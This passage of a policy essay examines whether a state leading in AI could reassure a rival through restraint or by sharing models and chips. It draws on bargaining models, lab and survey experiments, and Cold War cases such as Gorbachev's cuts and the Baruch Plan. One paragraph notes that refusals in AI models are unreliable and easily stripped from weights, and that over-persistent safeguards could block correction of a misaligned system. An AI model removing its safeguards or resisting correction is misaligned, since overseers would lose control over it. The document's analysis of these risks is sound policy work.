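If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then and attack the next day. It is also hard to know how much the leader should hand over, because a fortune by today's standards might be worth little to a state with powerful AI. Patell and Guest suggest using prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more abundant. A leader strong enough to overpower its rival might also be able to take its assets back by force.

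AI chips avoid some of these problems. The United States could house a large number of them in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the United States could keep using the chips, and an aggressive leader would have to overcome the host and the rival at the same time. The chips would still have to make up enough of the United States' computing power for their loss to outweigh the gains from dominance. A leader that had secretly built replacements at home would lose little if the host seized or destroyed the chips.

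A foreclosure guarantee goes further and makes exploitation impossible. The leader might build AI systems that lack the capabilities needed for dominance, or that refuse to help with it even when their operator asks. Delaney raises a similar possibility, in which American AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such strict limits.

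Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would have to confirm that the systems it knew about were safe and that no others existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help. The safeguard would also have to persist as AI systems helped to build their successors. A safeguard that persistent would itself be dangerous if it stopped people from correcting a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

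### When the rival is less than certain

These results come from an extreme case, in which Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be difficult, though perhaps possible with technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work. They are more hopeful about the present, when rivals are unsure both what American AI will be able to do and how the United States would use it. They suggest combining several modest measures, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. None of these would be enough alone, but together they might keep a rival from becoming fearful enough to attack.

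The earlier condition for an attack shows why partial reassurance could be enough. Suppose an attack would certainly work, and would mean a loss of 20 for the rival but prevent a loss of 100. If the rival is sure that the leader's AI will make dominance possible, it attacks once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the leader seeks dominance. If it thinks there is only a 25% chance that the AI will make dominance possible, that threshold rises to 80%. A signal that lowered the rival's estimate that the leader seeks dominance from 85% to 75% would then prevent a war, even though the rival still thought the leader was probably hostile.

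Analysts disagree about how worried rivals will be. Delaney estimated a roughly 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no single moment would offer a chance of total dominance. He thinks this makes mutual restraint more workable, though he agrees that promises alone would not create enough trust. In February 2026, he judged that Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, but by August officials in Beijing were privately anxious about Claude Mythos.

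Uncertainty can also make matters worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which of them is ahead. Each might then go to war believing it had a good chance of winning.

### Changing the balance of power

A leader could also make itself less dangerous, whatever its intentions. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two states that know everything about each other, including motives, so neither has anything to signal. They divide a territory over two periods, and holding all of it is worth 1 in each period.

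Suppose the rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war now and a 90% chance later, and the territory is worth 1 in each period. Fighting now gives the declining state a 60% chance of holding the territory for both periods, which is worth 1.2 minus the cost of war. A peaceful bargain can give it at most the whole territory now and, later, only what it could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 minus the same cost. That totals 1.1 minus the cost of war, so the declining state fights now. But if the rising state gives up enough capability now to keep its later chance of winning at 80% or less, both sides can accept a peaceful bargain.

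Chadefaux proves that in this basic model, shifts in power never cause war if the two states can bargain over power itself. One of his historical examples is the French minister Choiseul, who kept the rebuilt French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. In a laboratory experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had subjects play a two-stage bargaining game between a rising and a declining power. They found fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself.

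Patell and Guest leave this approach out of their paper because they study how to stop a state from exploiting a decisive advantage, not from acquiring one. The following extension of their game to capability sharing is not theirs, and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose either type of leader loses 10 by making a gift, a dominance seeker values dominance at 100, and each side loses 20 in an attack. If the leader is still certain to reach a decisive advantage after the gift, a dominance seeker will give, wait and gain a net 90. The rival learns nothing about the leader's motives and is no safer. If the gift instead removes any prospect of a decisive advantage, a dominance seeker will still make it, because losing 10 is better than losing 20 in an attack. The rival again learns nothing, but it is now safe from both types.

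A gift reveals something only if a dominance seeker would do better by refusing. In Patell and Guest's game, refusing is never better for a dominance seeker, because an attack always ends its bid for dominance. Suppose instead that attacks succeed 70% of the time. A dominance seeker that refuses and is attacked keeps a 30% chance of dominance, so its expected payoff is 30 − 20 = 10. It will make the gift only if its chance of dominance afterwards is above 20%, which would give it a higher expected payoff than refusing. A benign leader makes the gift regardless, to avoid the attack.

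If the rival initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader seeks dominance, and would lose 100 under the leader's rule, three possible gifts compare as follows.

| Chance of dominance after the gift | Would a dominance seeker give to avert an attack? | Rival's belief that the leader seeks dominance | Expected loss an attack would prevent | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 60% | 38 | Attacks |
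| 40% | Yes | 60% | 17 | Waits |
| 10% | No | 0% | 0 | Waits |

The 90% gift fails to prevent an attack, so neither type would make it. The 40% gift prevents an attack but doesn't reveal the leader's type. The 10% gift proves that the leader is benign, but the rival hardly needs that proof. Even if the rival still believed that the leader was probably hostile, attacking would prevent an expected loss of only 4 while causing it a loss of 20.

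The information is more useful when the rival loses little by attacking. Suppose the rival loses only 5 by launching a cyberattack, and a gift leaves the leader with a 15% chance of dominance. If the rival still thought the leader was 60% likely to be hostile, it would attack, because doing so would prevent an expected loss of 6.3. But only a benign leader would give so much, so a rival that understood this would wait.

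Changing the balance also helps with the type shift problem, because a later government with worse intentions would inherit a smaller advantage. But the size of the concession is hard to get right. Chadefaux points out that some capabilities come in large steps, as with a state's first nuclear weapon. A concession may then be too small to calm the rival or so large that it endangers the state making it. If an AI lead becomes decisive only past some threshold that nobody can locate in advance, a leader could easily make either mistake.

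### Would the leader's advantage return?

Unlike a navy that scraps a battleship, a leader that gives its rival a copy of a model still has the model. The gift narrows the gap only as far as the rival can use it, and only until the leader moves ahead again. Chadefaux acknowledges this kind of problem in his own theory, where a state that gives up weapons but keeps growing faster than its rival will eventually regain its superiority.

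If an AI leader kept overwhelming superiority after sharing its capabilities, the most likely reason would be its greater computing power. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that two states with equally capable models would not be equally powerful if one had more chips. The state with more chips could run the models more widely in its economy and armed forces. It could also use more AI to improve AI, which would give it better research assistants and then faster progress.

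Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Delaney therefore warns that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models, though it has an interest in the argument as an American developer that supports chip export controls. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) finds that Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite having far fewer chips than they would like. But developing a few models close to the frontier is easier than matching a rival that can run many more copies of its own.

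If a gift makes two states equally capable, but the leader's capability then doubles every six months and the recipient's doubles every year, the leader will be twice as capable after one year and four times as capable after two. Sharing training methods might slow this divergence, but the recipient would still have fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest capping the total computing power in each state's datacentres, which would address the difference in chips more directly. They also discuss capping the resources that go into each model, but a state with more chips overall could still use them to discover better algorithms.

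A leader could also promise to share each successor model, but it would have to decide each time whether to keep that promise. The temptation to stop would be greatest when a new model seemed likely to give it decisive superiority. A leader seeking dominance might share every model except that one. Regular sharing would still protect the recipient if it kept the recipient's capabilities close enough to the leader's for the recipient to respond before the leader could exploit the withheld model.

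Special chips might remove the leader's discretion over whether to share. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that could give another state private access to a leader's model, but not its weights, and prevent the leader from revoking that access. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that would not run a new model until its owner had shared it, but they think this would be hard without a trusted third party to hold the model.

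The recipient would also have to worry that the leader was keeping its best model secret and presenting its second-best as its best. OscarD notes that satellite images can help outsiders estimate a datacentre's capacity but don't show which algorithms are running inside it, and that this will matter more as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret projects might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, which is much more intrusive than testing a model after delivery.

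How much a hidden model matters depends on how fast AI improves. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, a rival with a slightly older model would still be hard to dominate. If AI research becomes largely automated and one breakthrough quickly leads to the next, a few months of secrecy could be enough to give the leader overwhelming superiority despite the sharing.

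## How do people and governments read costly gestures of goodwill?

The examples so far have assumed a rival that knows what each type of leader would be willing to give up and revises its beliefs by exactly the right amount. Real people also respond to costly gestures, but experiments suggest that they respond less than the theory predicts, and that the people most in need of reassurance respond least. American officials reacted in much the same way to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

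### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random. Each player learned whether they were benign or hostile and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The payoffs had the same structure as in Kydd's game, rescaled so that the second round paid between nothing and $1. The first-round stakes ranged from one fifth to twice those of the second round. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and said how confident they were.

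Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. As the first-round stakes rose, hostile players quickly stopped cooperating, while benign players continued to cooperate at higher stakes. Benign players therefore made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest. Partners trusted a cooperative player more when cooperating had been riskier. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

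But the effects were much smaller than the model predicts. Under 14 of the experiment's 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their actual cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%. The highest rate for any combination was 54%, when players knew that their partner had a two-thirds chance of being benign. When that chance was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

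Many benign players were too pessimistic about their partners. When cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, given how the other subjects actually behaved, benign players still defected 43% of the time. In one of these situations, a player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating first and $0.65 by defecting. The defectors also learned less from their partners. After a partner cooperated, the defectors' trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for benign players who had cooperated themselves. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Practice made little difference to how people played.

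In the earlier example, the rival thought there was a 60% chance that the leader sought dominance. If a gift of AI shifted its beliefs as much as a partner's cooperation shifted these players' beliefs, its estimate would fall to between 35% and 41%. The rival would still attack, because a cyberattack was worthwhile whenever the estimate was above about 17%.

Yoder and Haynes argue that policymakers probably reason more strategically than undergraduates. If so, the model would predict policymakers' behaviour more accurately. They also note that many of their subjects were studying economics at a highly ranked programme, so the difference might not be large.

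### Why the same gesture can divide its audience

The players in the Purdue experiment knew the odds that their partner was benign. Citizens and officials have to estimate those odds themselves, and they usually have strong views about their country's adversaries. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on how such views affect the way people interpret costly signals. The participants were members of the American public, and the experiments concerned the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

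Costly signals mainly increased trust among people who already needed the least reassurance, which pushed Americans further apart in their views of Iran. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's beliefs and finding fault with evidence that doesn't.

People can also diverge in this way without reasoning badly, if they disagree about what a hostile state would do. Suppose a dove thinks a leader is 60% likely to be benign, and that a dominance-seeking leader would be only 20% likely to share its AI. A hawk thinks the leader is 20% likely to be benign, and that a dominance-seeking leader would be 90% likely to share, perhaps as a trick. Both are certain that a benign leader would share. If the leader does share, Bayes' rule moves the dove from 60% to 88% and the hawk from 20% to 22%, so they disagree more than before.

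This is a problem for a leader hoping to prevent an attack, because it most needs to persuade the hawks in the rival's government. A larger gift would help only if it changed their minds about what a dominance-seeking leader would be willing to give up.

Governments also make these judgments in groups. In a large experiment by Kertzer and co-authors, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's determination to fight than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. The experiment didn't test judgments of goodwill, so it is only indirect evidence of how groups make them. But if groups are just as slow to revise their first impressions of goodwill, a committee of officials could be harder to reassure than the average survey respondent.

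### Power, past restraint and broken promises

A state's power affects whether others believe its assurances. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes a March 2018 study that asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens American forces in the region if Washington refuses and promises peaceful relations if it agrees.

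The researchers randomly varied two facts. Respondents read that either China or the United States was militarily superior in the region. They also read that China had either kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands or gone back and pressed Vietnam for more. The table gives the average effect of each change, on five-point scales for the two beliefs and a four-point scale for willingness to resist.

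| Change in the scenario | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Power made China's threats more believable and its promises less so. A record of restraint made its promises more believable without weakening its threats. Cebul and colleagues think this helps explain why the United States often fails to coerce weaker states, which doubt that giving in will bring them peace. In 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, gave up his nuclear programme after the United States repeatedly assured him that it would not press for his removal. Eight years later the United States joined a military intervention against him.

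In this scenario, a good record raised belief in China's assurances by more than China's power lowered it. That is mildly encouraging for a country leading in AI, but regional military superiority is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. The effects were also small, with the version of the Vietnam story people read accounting for only about 2% of the variation in how far they believed China's assurance.

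The Vietnam story also combines a broken promise with more aggressive behavior, because China reopens a settled deal. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two in a survey of 1,515 Americans. All of them read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

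When people learned that China had broken a commitment, their belief in its future commitments fell by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would believe those commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16 points, and the share fell by five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People seem to hold a broken promise against a rival more than against a friend. If Chinese audiences are similar, Beijing would judge the United States harshly for promising to share its models and then stopping.

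It is less clear that the prospect of such a judgment would make an American president keep a promise. Takei found no significant fall in respondents' willingness to work with either government after it broke its word. If other countries keep dealing with such a government, its loss of credibility may do it little harm. Punishment at home is also uncertain. Two earlier experiments found that Americans disapproved of leaders who broke commitments to peace, but Takei and a colleague repeated one of them and didn't get the same result.

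### What Gorbachev gave up

Surveys can't show what officials do when the stakes are real. The best-known historical case is Gorbachev's, which Kydd also used to illustrate his theory. Two of Gorbachev's concessions stand out.

In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Gorbachev had dropped his demands that the deal cover British and French missiles and that Reagan accept limits on missile defence. He also let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases, which earlier Soviet leaders had resisted.

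The treaty was a smaller Soviet sacrifice than it appears from the numbers alone. Soviet long-range missiles could still hit the same targets in Europe, and the treaty removed American Pershing II missiles that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. A hostile Soviet leader might have signed it for that reason alone. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger warned publicly in 1987 that removing the missiles could weaken the defence of Western Europe.

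The second concession was a greater sacrifice. In a speech at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He asked for nothing in return. Western planners had long feared a surprise armoured attack, and these forces would have helped carry it out. They also helped keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power. A Soviet leader who wanted to dominate Europe would have been especially reluctant to give up these forces, so the cut was a better signal than the treaty.

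### Who in Washington changed their mind?

Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union before Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations, the more convincing of the two gestures. He had called the country an "evil empire" in 1983, but when a reporter in Moscow asked him about the phrase in May 1988, six months before the speech, he replied that he had been talking about "another time, another era". His secretary of state, George Shultz, had also come to believe that Soviet policy was changing. Caspar Weinberger, who resigned as defence secretary shortly before the INF Treaty was signed, remained unconvinced. Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, suspected that Gorbachev wanted time to rebuild Soviet strength.

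George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, six weeks after Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, and ordered a lengthy review of policy towards Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. The administration's doubts faded mainly after Gorbachev let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall later that year.

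Officials thus drew different conclusions from the same concessions. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, offers an explanation based on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases, including the Reagan administration. She argues that policymakers' expectations and needs affect which evidence they find credible. They sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to vivid, personal information, such as their impressions of a foreign leader. Intelligence agencies focus on other evidence because of their own interests and routines.

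This fits Reagan, who had met Gorbachev three times by the end of 1987. He was also unusually ready to be persuaded, since he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, an aim many of his supporters disliked. In the same years, Gorbachev was also freeing dissidents, letting more Jews emigrate and allowing more open debate, so nobody can say how much of Reagan's change of heart came from the missiles.

Some of the trust may have come before the concessions. Greiner's *The INF Treaty in Perspective* argues that the treaty would have been impossible if Reagan and Gorbachev had not first come to trust each other. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) regards accepting inspections as an act of trust in itself, because letting an adversary's inspectors into one's bases means accepting some vulnerability. On this view, Gorbachev was able to reassure the United States partly because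 he had become less afraid of it. The frightened benign leader described earlier would find this harder, and an American government that fears China may need reassurance itself before it will share anything.

### Did Soviet decline force his hand?

Some scholars, notably the political scientist William Wohlforth, give more weight to economics. The Soviet economy was stagnating under an enormous military budget, and the country was falling behind the West in technology. If any Soviet leader would have had to make the same cuts, the cuts were not evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. In the model, this would be a pooling outcome, and sceptics like Gates would have been right to learn little from the cuts.

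Economic decline explains why Moscow wanted to save money better than it explains which cuts it made. A hostile leader could have cut forces elsewhere and kept the tank divisions facing NATO, or held out for equal American cuts. Soviet hardliners faced the same economy but wanted a different policy, and in August 1991 some of them tried to overthrow Gorbachev. It seems likely to me that decline made some concessions very probable, but that their size and location still revealed something about Gorbachev.

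The Soviet Union's decline made it less dangerous whatever its leaders wanted, so the West could relax because of Soviet weakness as well as Soviet gestures of goodwill. A large enough gift of AI would likewise give a rival two reasons to relax, since it could suggest goodwill and would reduce the giver's advantage.

### From missiles to models

None of these studies tested a transfer of AI or any other technology. In the laboratory game, a player who cooperated took a risk but gave the partner nothing useful in a later fight. The United States could watch Gorbachev destroy missiles and withdraw tanks, and it didn't have to use anything he had made. The leader in AI would keep a copy of any model it handed over, so its rival would find it harder to see what it had given up.

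If the United States were well ahead, it would also be acting from strength, so Beijing could not easily dismiss its gift as a concession forced by decline, as American sceptics dismissed Gorbachev's gestures. But Beijing might well conclude that the United States could share the capabilities and still stay ahead, particularly if its lead was growing. The survey findings, which describe how Americans see China, Japan and Iran, also provide no direct evidence about the small group of Chinese leaders who would judge an American gift.

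Timing may be the hardest part of Gorbachev's success to repeat. About two years passed between the INF Treaty and the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments, and he had to keep making concessions throughout. The destroyed missiles were still gone after two years, but an AI model shared at the start would be badly out of date if Chinese officials took as long as the Bush administration did to believe the motive was benign.

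## What happened when leaders offered to share strategic technology with a rival?

American leaders three times proposed something closer to capability sharing than Gorbachev's concessions, which gave the Americans nothing they could use. In 1945 the secretary of war wanted a partnership with the Soviet Union on atomic energy. In 1946 the United States offered to turn its atomic knowledge and plants over to an international authority, and in the 1980s Ronald Reagan promised to share a defence against nuclear missiles. None of these proposals led to a transfer. Their value as signals depends on what the United States would have handed over, what it would have lost by doing so, whether a later government could have broken the promise, and how Soviet leaders explained the offer.

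### Stimson's case for trusting Moscow

Five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed approaching Moscow directly about the atomic bomb. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, argued that the bomb now "virtually dominated" relations between the two countries. Britain was already a partner in developing it, and if the Americans left the Soviet Union out, he expected Soviet leaders to begin a secret and rather desperate arms race.

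Stimson thought the Soviets would get the bomb in four to twenty years whatever the United States did. The exact date mattered less to him than whether they would be willing partners by then. He thought that if American diplomats kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would become more suspicious of American motives and work harder on a bomb of their own. Five years later, John Herz named this kind of problem the security dilemma.

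He also claimed, more boldly, that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". In Kydd's model a state's type is fixed, so a generous act can only reveal the giver's type, but Stimson believed it could change the recipient. At the Potsdam conference that summer, he and President Harry Truman had discussed whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. By September he had decided that demanding political reform first would only cause resentment, while closer relations might speed reform up. He admitted that this meant "gambling on their good faith" and that the Soviets might build bombs a little sooner.

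Stimson's terms were more modest than his argument. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without the others' consent. They might also exchange later discoveries with commercial or humanitarian uses. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson that month, supported the plan but pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that it did not include telling the Soviets how to make a bomb.

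The United States would therefore have given up some of its head start but not its secrets. A later president could also have easily reversed the offer by releasing the impounded bombs and restarting the factories. Worse, a suspicious Soviet official might have noticed that if everybody stopped work at once, the United States would still have bombs in storage and the knowledge to make more, while the Soviet Union would have neither.

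### What the cabinet objected to

Truman put the question to his cabinet on 21 September. According to the notes in Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said they had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson disagreed. He said that if the United States shared this secret, it should, to be consistent, share all its other weapons too, and that it might give everything and receive nothing. He reminded the cabinet that the country had scrapped much of its navy and then gone to sleep until Japan attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying "a big stick", and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson wanted to keep the secret.

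These objectors were outnumbered. Six of those present agreed with Stimson outright, including Patterson and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. A seventh, Julius Krug, agreed but wanted to wait six months. John Snyder suggested using the issue to find out how far the United States could depend on other countries to cooperate. That would have made the offer a test of the Soviets rather than a signal to them.

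But the supporters did not agree to share much. Truman told the meeting he had in mind only an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge, and the Army had already published much of the basic science in August. Acheson thought secrecy was futile and dangerous, and he favoured a gradual exchange of information with Moscow. But he advised against disclosing anything substantial in the first approach, according to the summary of his memorandum in NonProArchive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Secretary of State James Byrnes thought it was too early to discuss international cooperation at all. Minutes published by the State Department record that he had "begged" Stimson not to recommend it.

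In October Truman assured Congress that any international talks would exclude how to manufacture the bomb. He reached an agreement with Britain and Canada in November, and American diplomats approached Moscow only in December. Stimson had wanted to consult the British first, but he had also wanted the United States to make a prompt, direct proposal to the Soviets. Nobody made that proposal, so there is no Soviet response to it and no evidence on whether trusting Stalin would have made him more trustworthy.

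### A plan to give up the monopoly in stages

The United States made an offer the following year. The United Nations had set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, and Acheson chaired a committee to prepare the American position. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, did most of the drafting. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

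The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's bomb material and every plant that could make it, and would spread the plants and stockpiles among many countries. Any government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but doing so would be an unmistakable warning, and the consultants estimated that the government would need about a year to turn them into a serious atomic threat.

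*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, describes a transition in which the United States would have to give up its atomic monopoly.

| Stage | What the United States would share | What it would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Theory and general descriptions, with almost no practical know-how | All its bombs, plants and production methods |
| The Authority starts work | Everything it knew about finding and controlling uranium and thorium, then other fields as the Authority entered them | Its bombs and plants |
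| Later, on a schedule still to be negotiated | Its plants, laboratory, stockpiles and knowledge of weapons | No national monopoly in either knowledge or facilities |

The plan would have been an enormous concession if carried out in full, but Moscow would have learned very little about American intentions from the first step. In December 1945 seven leading scientists from the bomb project had sorted its secrets into three groups: those to release immediately, those to release eventually for the sake of the country's own security, and those to keep until international control was working. The consultants found that everything the United Nations talks required was already public or in the first two groups, so a government seeking dominance would have had the same reasons to release it.

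The disclosures still carried some risk. The consultants thought that learning American theory might save a state acting in bad faith no time, or "a year or so", but they could not be more precise without knowing how far its own programme had got. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position", because the plants would still be on its territory. A Soviet reader could have inferred from this that Washington could stop halfway and keep the bomb.

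*The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), recounts that the consultants had not wanted to write about stages because they thought it bad tactics to build distrust of other countries into the proposal. Acheson's committee insisted. One of its members, the government science adviser Vannevar Bush, argued that the United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Bush's fears were reasonable, and they match those of the frightened benign leader described earlier.

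Sharing in stages protects such a leader, but it also delays when its rival learns anything about its intentions. In the earlier numerical example, a dominance-seeking leader would give up anything less than 0.6 of its lead to win the rival's trust. If the American plan had required giving up a tenth of the lead at each stage, a dominance-seeking United States could have completed the first five stages without revealing its aim. The Soviet Union would have had to keep cooperating through those stages while it still had no bomb.

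### Who would give up what first?

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. To win confirmation, Baruch had promised the Senate in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June, proposed that the world first agree on a system of control, put it into operation and set punishments for violators. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy.

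Baruch added a condition that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto punishment for atomic violations. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed this. Baruch told the delegates that before a country gives up a winning weapon, it "must have more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but the Soviet Union could have said the same about the bomb it was trying to build.

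Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out how to supervise the ban.

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its uranium, inspect its territory and manage its atomic plants before the United States gave up any bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise it could not check. Each government asked the other to take the first large risk, so neither proposal was strong evidence of benign intent.

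The Americans promised to stop making bombs once effective safeguards existed, but gave no date. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure the rest of the world could not arm against them. In October Baruch asked publicly why America alone should make sacrifices through "unilateral disarmament in the cause of good will". That was a reasonable question for a negotiator, but Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988 were a unilateral sacrifice of this kind.

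### Why Moscow saw a scheme to keep the monopoly

In a speech on 29 October 1946, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else". The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses papers from Stalin's archive to show how closely Stalin and Molotov managed the Soviet position.

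Some of what they saw supported Molotov's reading. In July, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini atoll. Later that month Congress passed a law forbidding the exchange of atomic information with foreign countries, even for industrial use, until Congress declared that effective safeguards were in place. A future Congress could therefore have held up the most valuable disclosures, although an approved treaty could override the law. The Soviet Union could also count on few votes at the United Nations, so America's friends could have punished it if it had no veto.

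Soviet officials also had no way of telling what the Americans were holding back. The consultants had foreseen this, writing that delegates would need to know enough about the field to recognise that nobody had withheld anything important. But when the commission's scientists concluded that control was technically feasible, the Soviet representative called the information behind their finding "limited and incomplete".

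Moscow distrusted American aims in any case. In September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Novikov (1946), warned in *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US* that the Truman administration wanted to dominate the world politically, militarily and economically. A government that already believed this would have seen an American plan to give an international body power over every country's uranium as part of the same effort.

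Even a better offer might have failed. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already brought him many of the American secrets. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If so, Stalin was not waiting for evidence of goodwill. In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council, and the talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

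The plan may still have been sincere. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, judged that by January 1947 the American army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked". Wu notes that this may be why American officials were so vague about when they would give up the bomb. Giving it up would have been a stronger signal the more it weakened the United States, but that also made officials less willing to set a date.

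American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Their estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, and Wu suggests that these estimates encouraged them to think they could insist on their own terms.

### Reagan's promise to share missile defence

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles, partly based in space. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Soviets feared that a country with such a shield could strike first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left. Reagan responded by offering to share the technology. He made the offer before he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, but Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

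At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate their long-range nuclear missiles. The obstacle was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. Gorbachev wanted both sides to stay in the treaty for ten years and keep any work on space-based defences inside laboratories during that time. Reagan accepted the ten years but not the restriction to laboratories, and wanted to be free to deploy a defence afterwards.

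At the last session, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan asked what objection there could be to defences once the missiles were gone, "unless something is being hidden". He compared SDI to a safeguard in case somebody built new missiles, and said, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it."

Gorbachev replied at the summit that he could not take the offer seriously. He asked why the Americans would share their most advanced defence when they would not even share their oil-drilling technology with the Soviet Union.

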